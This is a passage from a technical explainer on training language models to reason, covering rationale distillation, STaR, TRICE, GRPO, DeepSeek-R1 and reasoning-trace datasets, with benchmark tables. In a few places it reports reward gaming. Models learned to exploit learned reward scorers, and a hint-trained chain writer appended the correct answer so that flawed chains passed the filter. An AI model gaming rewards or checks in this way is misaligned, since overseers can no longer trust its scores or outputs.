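| CoT-T5 3B | 38.40 | 36.18 | 37.29 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 38.57 | 40.99 | 39.78 |
| CoT-T5 11B | 42.20 | 42.56 | 42.38 |

Kim and colleagues report gains of 4.34 points for the smaller model and 2.60 for the larger when the models use chains of thought. The reported figure for the larger model seems to be a mistake that understates the gain. It matches the rise in the average column, while the chain-of-thought column rose by 3.63 points.

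Before this training, both models were less accurate when they wrote a chain. Afterwards, writing a chain raised the smaller model's accuracy by about two points, though its direct answers became slightly less accurate. The larger model, with 11 billion parameters, improved both with and without a chain. Training on the rationales closed most of the gap between the two, but the model was still marginally more accurate without a chain.

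The results also varied widely between tasks. With chains, the larger model's score rose from 28.8% to 41.8% at tracking three shuffled objects, but fell from 66.4% to 55.4% on logical deduction with three objects. Answering directly would have given it 75.0% on the deduction task.

The variety of tasks seems to have mattered more than the number of examples. A random 10,000 of the new rationales, spread over all 1,060 tasks, improved Flan-T5 more than all 180,000 examples from the nine older datasets. The comparison slightly favours the new data, because Flan-T5 had already trained on the older datasets and had less to learn from them.

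Three smaller experiments point the same way:

- **T0:** Kim and colleagues trained T0, an older instruction-following model with 3 billion parameters, on 644,000 rationales from 163 tasks. Its average on 11 unseen datasets rose from 51.4% to 60.1%, close to the 60.8% of a T0 model nearly four times its size. But the trained model scored 59.7% even when it answered directly, so almost all of the gain came from training on rationales and very little from writing them at test time.
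- **Other languages:** They used ChatGPT to translate 60,000 to 80,000 rationales into each of five languages and trained a separate copy of a 3.7-billion-parameter multilingual model on each. On translated school maths problems, accuracy rose from 0% to 7.6% in Korean and from 7.2% to 15.6% in French.
- **Few examples:** They adapted the 11-billion-parameter models to two legal and two medical datasets with only 64 training examples each. CoT-T5, trained on rationales for these, averaged 69.0%, compared with 66.6% for Flan-T5 trained on the answers. Flan-T5 did worse with rationales, at 65.2%, so a model seems to need broad practice with chains before a few dozen more will help. ChatGPT reached 55.0%, but it had to learn from examples in its prompt, and all 64 would not fit.

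### The price and quality of the rationales

Kim and colleagues say that they chose Codex largely because their budget was limited and OpenAI let researchers use it free of charge until June 2023. Their spending is therefore little guide to what 1.84 million rationales cost to produce. A rough estimate can be based on the price that Ho and colleagues paid for a similar model, assuming 100 tokens per rationale and 1,500 per prompt, including its worked examples. The total is about $15,000 if each prompt is paid for once and yields five rationales, or about $59,000 if every rationale needs its own paid prompt. Both figures leave out the rationales that failed the filters. Even the higher one is about a ninetieth of the $5.3 million that crowdworkers would have cost at the prices in the earlier budget, so the economic case for using a model as teacher doesn't depend on free access.

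The dataset is hard to reproduce because OpenAI stopped supporting Codex in June 2023. Kim and colleagues had two other models, Bard and Claude, write rationales for a sample of 150 questions and found their quality comparable on automatic measures. On similar measures, Codex's rationales roughly matched those the authors had written.

A teacher model that already has the answer writes a rationale to justify it, and the rationale can reach the right conclusion from false steps. Kim and colleagues print eight rationales that they say they did not cherry-pick, and at least three contain a plain error. In one, the task is to remove the duplicate characters from a string that has several. According to the rationale, there are none and the output will equal the input, but it then gives the correct, shorter string. Another justifies the answer that Bill Clinton nominated Stephen Breyer to the Supreme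 Court by placing the nomination within five years of 1998 or 1999, dates that are not in the question. The third explains the meaning of option D correctly but attributes it to option A, then gives D as the answer.

The filters passed all three because the right answer appears in the text. SFT then raises the probability of the false steps as much as the true ones. How much this harms a student is unclear. Ho and colleagues' experiment suggests that flawed chains are better than no chains, and CoT-T5 improved despite them. But a student that has learned to write plausible text before a given answer isn't given the answer at test time, when it is supposed to use the steps to find it. Li and colleagues often saw their students write a promising chain and then choose the wrong option in the last few tokens. They also warn that a coherent chain does not show how the model reached its answer,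 even when the answer is right.

The conclusion is also limited because Kim and colleagues dropped tasks such as sentiment analysis and telling word senses apart. Wang and colleagues found that human-written rationales lowered PaLM's accuracy on the same kinds of task. The gains from the CoT Collection therefore come from training on tasks for which the teacher model could write useful rationales, and they don't show that rationales help with every kind of language task.

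### Small models in 2026

Scores of around 40% on BIG-Bench Hard are now out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) covers open models that can write a reasoning trace before they respond. The scores below are percentages. Gemma 4's scores are with this reasoning mode on, and the older Gemma 3 has no such mode. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each BIG-Bench Hard task with a harder one that tests a similar skill.

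| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion | 37.5 | 21.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion | 42.5 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 77.5 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 20.8 | 19.3 |

The parameter counts for the two smallest models exclude large lookup tables for tokens. Including them, the models have 5 and 8 billion parameters. The 12-billion-parameter model scores higher on the harder benchmark than CoT-T5 11B did on the original. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, scored 7.9% on the harder benchmark, partly because 43% of its responses contained no answer that a program could extract.

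Small models also no longer need encouragement to reason, or a minimum length like the one Kim and colleagues imposed on Flan-T5. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) switched off any built-in reasoning mode in 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters and asked for the final answer without any working. On GSM8K, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time, and about 63% of these longer replies contained a real reasoning step.

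Ariel and colleagues could get a true direct answer only by writing the opening of the reply themselves and cutting the model off after 16 tokens. They compared the methods on the competition problems from MATH-500 that models had answered at length when asked for the answer alone. Accuracy was 17.7% with the forced answers, 38.0% with the long replies and 46.9% with a requested chain. The apparent benefit of a chain is therefore about 9 or 29 points, depending on what counts as a direct answer. The benefit also depends on the task, with a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.

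## Reasoning steps the model writes itself, filtered by the answer

A model can also write its own training chains if a program can check the answers. Zelikman and colleagues proposed one such method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. It needs only about ten human-written rationales and no larger model. Each round of training improves the model, which can then write correct chains for more problems.

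### How STaR works

STaR starts with a pretrained model, a set of problems with known answers and the ten or so example rationales. It then repeats five steps:

1. The model reads the examples and a problem, then writes a chain and an answer.
2. A program keeps the chain if the answer matches the known one.
3. If it doesn't match, the model gets the problem again with the correct answer as a hint and writes a new chain. The program keeps this chain if it ends in the right answer, and leaves the hint out of the training data.
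4. SFT on all the kept chains produces a new model. This training always starts from the original pretrained model, to avoid overfitting.
5. The new model writes the chains for the next round. The loop ends when accuracy stops improving.

Step 2 is the same answer filtering that Ho and colleagues applied to a teacher's chains. Researchers also call it rejection sampling, especially when the model writes several chains per problem. STaR shows the model the correct answer only after it gets a problem wrong, whereas the teacher for the CoT Collection always saw the answer.

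Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The figures are in per cent correct:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with example chains | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Trained on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% accuracy of a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger that had been trained on answers alone. On sums of up to five digits, it reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for training on answers alone. The first round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Small models now score far higher on such tasks, but developers still use versions of this loop.

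The hints helped on CommonsenseQA. In arithmetic, they let the model learn sums of several lengths at once instead of one length after another. On GSM8K they made little difference, because they produced usable chains for only about 1% of the training problems. The final GSM8K model had trained on only about 30% of the problems.

Crowdworkers who ranked rationales for CommonsenseQA were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's to human-written ones. The human rationales were a weak comparison because they came from CoS-E, the dataset with "A frisbee floats on air". Zelikman and colleagues take the result as a sign of how hard it is to get good rationales from people.

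### Four chains for Roger's problem

Suppose that a model can write only four chains for Roger's problem, with these made-up probabilities:

| Chain | Text | Probability | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. | 0.3 | keeps it |
| B | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. | 0.4 | drops it |
| C | 2 cans of 3 make 5. 5 + 5 = 11. | 0.1 | keeps it |
| D | 2 cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 12. | 0.2 | drops it |

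Chain C contains two mistakes that cancel out. The filter checks only the final answer, 11, so it keeps the chain, and SFT then makes the model more likely to write "2 cans of 3 make 5". The reasoning in chain D is better until the last sum, but the filter drops the whole chain. If the model could write only B and D, the filter would drop both and the problem would yield no training data.

Lucky guesses are rarer in arithmetic than in multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess passes the filter 20% of the time, whatever the reasoning. With yes-or-no questions, it would pass half the time.

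Zelikman and colleagues tried to limit the number of right answers reached through bad reasoning by taking only the model's most probable chain for each problem. When they sampled more varied chains, more right answers came from bad reasoning and the trained models were worse. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless. This was less of a problem in later work with stronger models. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, sampled varied chains from a version of Google's PaLM 2. They saw some right answers with wrong reasons, but the model still improved on most tasks. They suggest that a better model writes more good chains from the start.

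### The chain as a hidden variable

Phan and colleagues also explain why training on filtered chains works. The dataset contains the question x and the answer a, but not the chain r that connects them. In statistics, r is a latent (hidden) variable. The probability that the model gives the right answer is a sum over every chain it could write:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

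For Roger's problem, only chains A and C end in 11, so the sum is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Training should raise this total. No computer can add up all possible chains for a real model, but the gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) has a convenient form. If the chain fully determines the answer, then

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi_\theta(r \mid x, a)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\right]$$

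The term in brackets is the ordinary SFT update for one chain. The formula averages this update over the chains the model would write, given that they end in the right answer, and these are the chains that answer filtering collects. In the example, three quarters of the kept chains are A and one quarter are C. SFT on freshly filtered chains therefore raises the total probability of the right answer. The formula does not depend on whether the steps are valid, and the total would be the same if chain C had all of the 0.4.

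STaR only approximates this, for two reasons. It trains for many steps on one batch of chains, which stop matching what the model would write as it changes. It also trains on a problem only when the model solves it, which multiplies the average update by p, the probability of the right answer. A problem the model solves half the time therefore counts 50 times as much as one it solves 1% of the time. Phan and colleagues argue that a model trained this way may stop learning from hard problems. STaR's hints are meant to address this, but they don't always produce a usable chain.

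TRICE stores one correct chain per problem, which the model initially writes with a hint. At each training step, the model writes a new chain for each problem in the batch, which replaces the stored one only if it is correct. TRICE trains on the stored chain either way, so a hard problem with a stored chain counts as much as an easy one. The full version also lowers the probability of the wrong chains, which makes the updates less noisy and lets the model learn from its failures too, as in preference optimisation.

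Phan and colleagues compared the methods on PaLM 2. They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a short series of input vectors that go before the question. The figures are in per cent correct:

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 19.4 | 70.4 |
| Human-written chains | 58.6 | not tested |
| STaR | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9 | 64.6 |
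| TRICE, right chains only | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| TRICE, full version | 74.7 | 72.8 |

TRICE clearly beat STaR on both benchmarks. By the end of training, TRICE had found a correct chain for about 99% of the GSM8K training problems, while STaR had found one for 80%. On BIG-Bench Hard, STaR did worse than training on answers alone. Each task had only about 150 training examples, and STaR had nearly memorised its chains for them, so it kept generating the same ones.

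Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE also outperforms plain rejection sampling, but their results support this only on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, rejection sampling scored about three points higher. A likely reason is that the model could already solve most of the problems, so rejection sampling missed few of them.

On GSM8K, both rejection sampling and TRICE beat training on human-written chains by at least 14 points, which is the most important comparison for deciding who should write the chains. A model's own chains are already in its own style, while Phan and colleagues suggest that much of the training on human-written chains goes into reproducing a person's phrasing, which takes far more information than reproducing the reasoning.

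They also saw that hints can go wrong. In a related method, they trained a second copy of the model to write chains when given the answer. It learned to write the chain it would have written anyway and then add the correct answer, which lets a chain pass the filter even when its steps lead to a different answer.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is similar to STaR, but the model usually writes new chains after every small update, so they don't become stale. Training also usually makes wrong chains less likely, not just right ones more likely.

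The size of each push depends on the chain's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than expected. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often as large as the model, to predict the reward. DeepSeek's alternative is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of G chains for the same problem, and the advantage compares each reward R_i with the rest of the group:

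$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

As a group, the four chains for Roger's problem have rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and C get an advantage of +1, and B and D get −1. Training raises the probability of A and C, including C's mistakes, and lowers that of B and D, including D's correct first step. If only one chain in four were right, that chain would get +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for differing too much from an earlier copy of itself.

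When all four chains are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a small constant to it, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.) The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves, just as in STaR without hints. It also learns nothing from a problem it always solves.

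Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger in groups where nearly all the chains are right or nearly all are wrong, because the deviation in those groups is small. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this among GRPO's biases, but it partly corrects STaR's neglect of hard problems. With large groups, a problem that the model solves half the time counts about 10 times as much as one it solves 1% of the time, instead of 50 times. The correction requires at least one right chain in the group, and for a problem with a 1% success rate, a group of 16 chains contains one only about 15% of the time.

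### DeepSeek-R1 with and without initial fine-tuning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how R1-Zero was trained without SFT, starting from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek used a short template to prompt the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following the format. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 chains for each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million chains in all. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such scorers during long training.

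Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. No one had written examples of this behaviour for the training. But reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model already produces now and then, and the pretrained model had probably seen some similar reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and a lot of mathematics and code.

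R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added two stages of SFT for R1. The first, the "cold start", used a few thousand traces that R1-Zero wrote and a program filtered for correct answers and a readable format. People rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. For the second stage, after a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to collect about 600,000 reasoning examples from the improved model and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks. As in STaR, it then trained the original pretrained model on the new data, rather than the improved model. A final round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

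In the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for secondary schools, and IFEval measures how well a model follows formatting instructions.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning alone | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
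| R1 after the cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| After SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| R1, after the second reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

SFT here mainly made the model usable. R1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero, but it is only slightly better on AIME and clearly worse on CNMO. In the fourth row, SFT alone on good chains took the pretrained model to 78.1% on AIME, about the same as reinforcement learning alone. But those chains came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT was passing on a skill that the earlier training had developed.

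The chains were also cheap. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating the SFT data at $10,000 in computing time, or about 1.2 cents per example, although the examples average more than 5,000 tokens. Crowdworkers cost $2.89 per problem in the earlier budget for school maths. DeepSeek's $10,000 excludes the cost of the people who edited and checked text, and of the reinforcement learning that made the model good enough to write the chains. The computing time for all the training of R1-Zero and R1, excluding pretraining, cost $294,000.

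### Does SFT only memorise?

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, a widely cited experiment seemed to show that reinforcement learning worked better than supervised fine-tuning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right".

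With the new card values, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In navigation, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of each step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Versions of both tasks with images showed the same pattern. The collapse in navigation suggests that the SFT model kept giving compass directions regardless of the instructions. Chu and colleagues still needed a round of SFT before reinforcement learning would work, because SFT stabilised the format of the model's output.

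More recent evidence supports the same view. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning consistently beat SFT when models reasoned before translating legal texts. In their October 2026 survey, Yu and colleagues cite studies in which SFT on mathematics made models worse at general tasks.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that these comparisons gave SFT poor conditions. It points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought, and that another well-known comparison stopped SFT early. According to Yu and colleagues, SFT does generalise given long chains, enough training, good data and a strong base model. In one study they cite, SFT on chains with varied prompts generalised better than reinforcement learning. Other studies found benefits from training on chains with wrong answers.

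*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) compares sources of SFT data. SFT on chains from a model trained by reinforcement learning generalised much better than SFT on chains from Qwen3-14B, an open model, though still not as well as reinforcement learning itself. The paper also proves, for a simplified setting, that SFT falls behind on unfamiliar problems when its data covers too few solution methods, and can catch up as the data covers more. This fits with how the models are trained, since SFT teaches a model to copy the solution methods in its data, whereas reinforcement learning has the model try out its own.

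The slogan is therefore too strong as a general claim about SFT, but it describes fairly well what happens when the training text is narrow, with short answers or a single way of solving each problem.

Researchers also disagree about whether to use SFT before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues cite experiments on models that process images and text, in which SFT helped weak base models and harmed strong ones. They also cite Limozin and colleagues (2026), who found that bugs in a training framework had caused some of the reported advantages of more complicated mixtures. With the bugs fixed, plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning did best. Early SFT checkpoints (saved copies of the model) seem to be better starting points than later ones, perhaps because too much imitation leaves the model with fewer approaches to try. Better scores after SFT don't reliably predict better scores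 after reinforcement learning.

### The work that people still have to do

Answer filtering and reinforcement learning remove most of the work of writing reasoning steps, but they still need problems with answers that a program can check. People wrote most of these problems. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 used about 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by programs. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too difficult to check without translating them into a formal language. The science questions had four to eight options, so the model would sometimes have earned the reward by guessing.

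Checking code takes extra preparation because contest websites do not publish their tests. When DeepSeek collected coding problems for the cold start, it had a language model write new tests, then ran people's past submissions to see whether correct programs passed and faulty ones failed.

Guo and colleagues argue that better reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, not large-scale human annotation. Their argument is convincing for mathematics and programming contests, but they accept that writing and similar tasks have no reliable verifier. For general requests, R1's training used learned reward models to score helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. With more steps of this training, the model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

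## Long reasoning traces and which properties of the data matter

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 mostly on long reasoning traces. Unlike the older rationales, which go straight to the conclusion, these traces also contain the work that a finished solution leaves out. For Roger's problem, a trace might restate the question and add 5 + 2 + 3, which counts cans as if they were balls. It might then point out the mistake, start again, get 11, and check the answer by counting up from 5 to 8 to 11.

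Much of this extra text may be unnecessary. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, one trained to write traces and one that answers more directly. When both were right, the trace-writing version wrote five to eight times as many tokens. When the direct version got the start of the other's trace as a hint, it needed only about 12% of the tokens to succeed.

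### Building a trace dataset

Dataset builders start with a pool of problems and remove any that closely resemble the benchmarks they plan to use. A teacher model then writes one or more reasoning traces for each problem, and the builders decide which to keep. Two projects from 2025 used very different amounts of data.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, wanted the simplest method that would work. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, about half of them from websites with maths problems, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They removed about 7,400 because of technical errors or bad formatting. To keep only hard questions, they then dropped any that either of two Qwen2.5 models solved, which left 24,496. Finally, they repeatedly chose a subject at random and took one question from it, favouring questions with long traces, until they had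 1,000 questions from 50 subjects.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, built a set of 1.2 million traces: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to choose each step of the procedure, usually training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 31,600 traces and testing it on eight benchmarks. The source of the questions mattered most. The average score differed by 17.2 points between the best and worst sources of programming questions. Questions from the two best sources gave 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for a mixture of 16 sources. In mathematics and programming, keeping the questions that a model rated as hardest, or that drew the longest answers, added another 4 to 6 points over choosing questions at random.

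Two of their results make such datasets easier to build. In mathematics, model-written questions worked as well as human-written ones. Using several traces per question also worked about as well as using single traces for more questions, so the final recipe uses 16 traces per question. At that rate, 1.2 million traces need only about 75,000 questions.

### A thousand traces or a million

Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 1,000 traces took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the price at a few tens of dollars. The model solved 15 of the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems, up from 8 before fine-tuning. It solved 17 when a program stopped it from ending its trace and added the word "Wait", which often made it check its work.

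Training on all 59,000 traces took 394 GPU-hours, and the resulting model answered 16 problems correctly, only one more than the model trained on the selected 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the larger set offers no substantial gain. But their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −13 to +20 percentage points, or from four problems fewer to six more, so the test could easily have missed a useful improvement. The test better supports their claim that selection matters. A model trained on a thousand randomly chosen traces got 11 correct answers, and one trained on a thousand chosen only for variety got 8, no more than the model got before training.

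Other results suggest that a small dataset is enough only for some student models. The table gives the AIME 2024 accuracy, in per cent, of models from both projects and of the models they used for comparison.

| Training set | Traces | Student's parameters | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, selected | 1,000 | 32 billion | 50.0 |
| s1, everything | 59,000 | 32 billion | 53.3 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 32 billion | 63.3 |
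| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 32 billion | 72.6 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 7 billion | 14.3 |
| OpenThoughts, first version | 114,000 | 7 billion | 29.3 |
| OpenThoughts, second version | 1 million | 7 billion | 60.7 |
| OpenThoughts, third version | 1.2 million | 7 billion | 69.0 |

Trained on Bespoke-Stratos, a set of traces from DeepSeek-R1, the larger student reached 63.3% but the smaller one only 14.3%. With over a million traces, a 7-billion-parameter student almost matched the best of the larger ones. Each version of OpenThoughts also improved the recipe, so the gains did not come from quantity alone. But Guha and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on s1's follow-up set and on LIMO, another small selection, and both gave worse results than their own data.

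Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a model has already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that fine-tuning on a thousand traces merely activates the ability. In their survey, Yu and colleagues cite an extreme case in which ten examples were enough, as well as several studies in which weak models struggled to learn from long traces. If activation is the right explanation, a small dataset works when the model already has the skills, and a smaller model probably has fewer of them.

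### Traces that end in the wrong answer

Only 53.6% of s1's 1,000 traces reach the right answer, according to the researchers' own automatic grading. They kept the rest to capture the process of reasoning. STaR and DeepSeek filtered out traces with wrong answers, but later experiments mostly support keeping them.

Guha and colleagues tested answer filters on training sets of equal size. For maths questions, training on 31,600 randomly chosen traces gave an average score of 41.6%, while training on the same number of GPT-verified traces gave 40.0%. Some filters did slightly better than random selection in programming and science, but none clearly beat keeping everything, so the final dataset does not filter answers.

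Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* and trained students on wrong traces alone. Their teacher, Qwen3-4B, wrote 16 traces for each of 3,000 maths problems; 22,222 traces ended in the right answer and 25,778 did not. Students trained on the wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on the right ones. That figure includes what the students could do before training, so it is more informative to compare their improvement, which was 94.7% as large with wrong traces as with right ones. In general knowledge, science and programming, the two groups on average scored within about a point of each other.

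The students did more than memorise their training text. When Yu, Liang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student on problems paired only with wrong traces, its accuracy on those same problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%. Training on correct traces raised it to 36.4%. Two larger models also improved on new problems after training on a few hundred that they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The researchers conclude that students mainly learn a way of working, such as breaking a problem down and sustaining a long derivation, and apply it to knowledge they already have.

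"Wrong" here refers only to the final answer. Of the four chains for Roger's problem, chain D, which fails only at the last sum, would be in the wrong set, and chain C, whose two mistakes cancel out, would be in the right set. The wrong set also leans towards hard problems, because a problem that the teacher solved twice in 16 attempts supplied 2 traces to the right set and 14 to the wrong set. Other studies have found hard problems more useful, so this difference could hide some of the harm done by errors. The main experiments also used the teacher with its long reasoning mode switched off, although the researchers report the same pattern with other teachers.

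Adding incorrect traces helped most when correct ones were scarce. With only 512 correct traces, adding five incorrect ones for each raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. Part of this gain may come from having six times as much text.

*Hint Tuning* reports a similar result, but the evidence is much weaker. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a model that already wrote traces, to shorten them. Training on all 1,000 of their traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3% for training on only the 421 that ended correctly. On HMMT 2025, another competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. Each test has only 30 problems, so these gaps amount to 15 problems against 13, and 16 against 10.

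On 30 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, or nearly three problems, so a gap of two problems is weak evidence. The gap of six is larger, but the same method's HMMT score differs by about as much between the ablation, where it is 53.3%, and the main results, where it averages 32.7% over 16 attempts per problem. Filtering also removed more than half the data, including many of the longest traces, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of correctness from that of quantity or length. Before this training, the model had solved 22 of the AIME problems.

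*Shape of Thought* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why errors may matter so little. According to Yu and colleagues, it found that models could learn better from chains paraphrased by a language model than from chains constructed by hand, even when the paraphrases contained errors. Text that resembles what the student model would write seems easier to learn from, as Phan and colleagues also suggested.

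### Order, content and the quality of steps

In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), summarised by Yu and colleagues, disrupting the structure of the training traces lowered the student's performance more than corrupting their content. Corrupting the content would turn Roger's first step into "2 cans of 3 make 7". Disrupting the structure, for example by shuffling the steps, would put "5 + 6 = 11" before the step that produces the 6.

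This fits with how SFT works. In the shuffled version, the student has to predict a 6 that nothing earlier in the text explains, so it learns to guess. In the corrupted version, it still learns to multiply before it adds, and it may already have learned in pretraining that 2 × 3 is 6. Corruption would do more harm if the student had not already learned the correct facts. How far the finding extends to steps that are merely vague is part of the argument about ambiguity.

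Do and colleagues (2025) seem to take the opposite view. Yu and colleagues report that a correct final answer was not enough to identify good training examples. Choosing examples whose steps were relevant to the problem and followed from one another improved the student further. Other researchers in the survey found that removing repetitive steps saved tokens and improved performance, and that keeping mistaken steps could help a student learn to check and backtrack.

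These results conflict less than they seem to. Yu, Liang and colleagues show that the final answer is a poor guide to how much a model learns from a trace, and Do and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the opposite direction. Relevance and coherence are also closer to structure than to truth, since chain D is coherent but wrong, and a trace can reach 11 after a page of irrelevant remarks. None of this establishes that false steps are harmless, because the wrong traces in these experiments came from capable teachers and probably contained mostly true steps.

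The evidence on variety is harder to reconcile. Yu, Liang and colleagues sampled 128 traces for each of 500 problems and got almost the same results as with 4 traces for each of 16,000. But the survey cites a study that found varied prompts critical for generalisation. Yu, Liang and colleagues both trained and tested the student on mathematics, so it may have needed few new methods. A student that faces unfamiliar rules, as in Chu and colleagues' card game, may need more variety.

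Studies also disagree about how trace length affects learning. In their survey, Yu and colleagues describe a common view that models learn more from longer chains, and one study in which length mattered more than difficulty. In another study, accuracy first rose and then fell as traces got longer, and the best length was greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models. Yu and colleagues warn that many such findings are only correlations, since longer traces also tend to come from harder problems and different teachers.

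### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

A model with lower benchmark scores can be the better teacher. In Guha and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 beat the much smaller QwQ-32B by 9 points on a programming benchmark and by 8 and 23 points on two science benchmarks. But students trained on QwQ's traces for maths questions averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for those trained on R1's. Being weaker does not in itself make a model a better teacher, since students trained on traces from the still smaller Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged only 30.6%.

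Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, looked for the cause by comparing two teachers of similar ability, a later version of R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Both generated traces for the same set of about 500,000 maths problems, and the researchers kept only traces with the right answer. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five maths benchmarks. Each figure is based on repeated attempts, so it is more stable than the result of a single run on 30 problems.

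| Student | Trained on R1's traces | Trained on gpt-oss's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |

R1's traces were easier for the student models to imitate. The students' average loss per token fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 on R1's text but stayed around 0.6 on gpt-oss's. After training, about three quarters of the tokens in R1's traces had a loss below 0.1, meaning the students gave them a probability above 90% and could learn little more from them. The high losses were on words that determine where the reasoning goes next, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in R1's traces, and "Thus", "Check" and "yields" in gpt-oss's.

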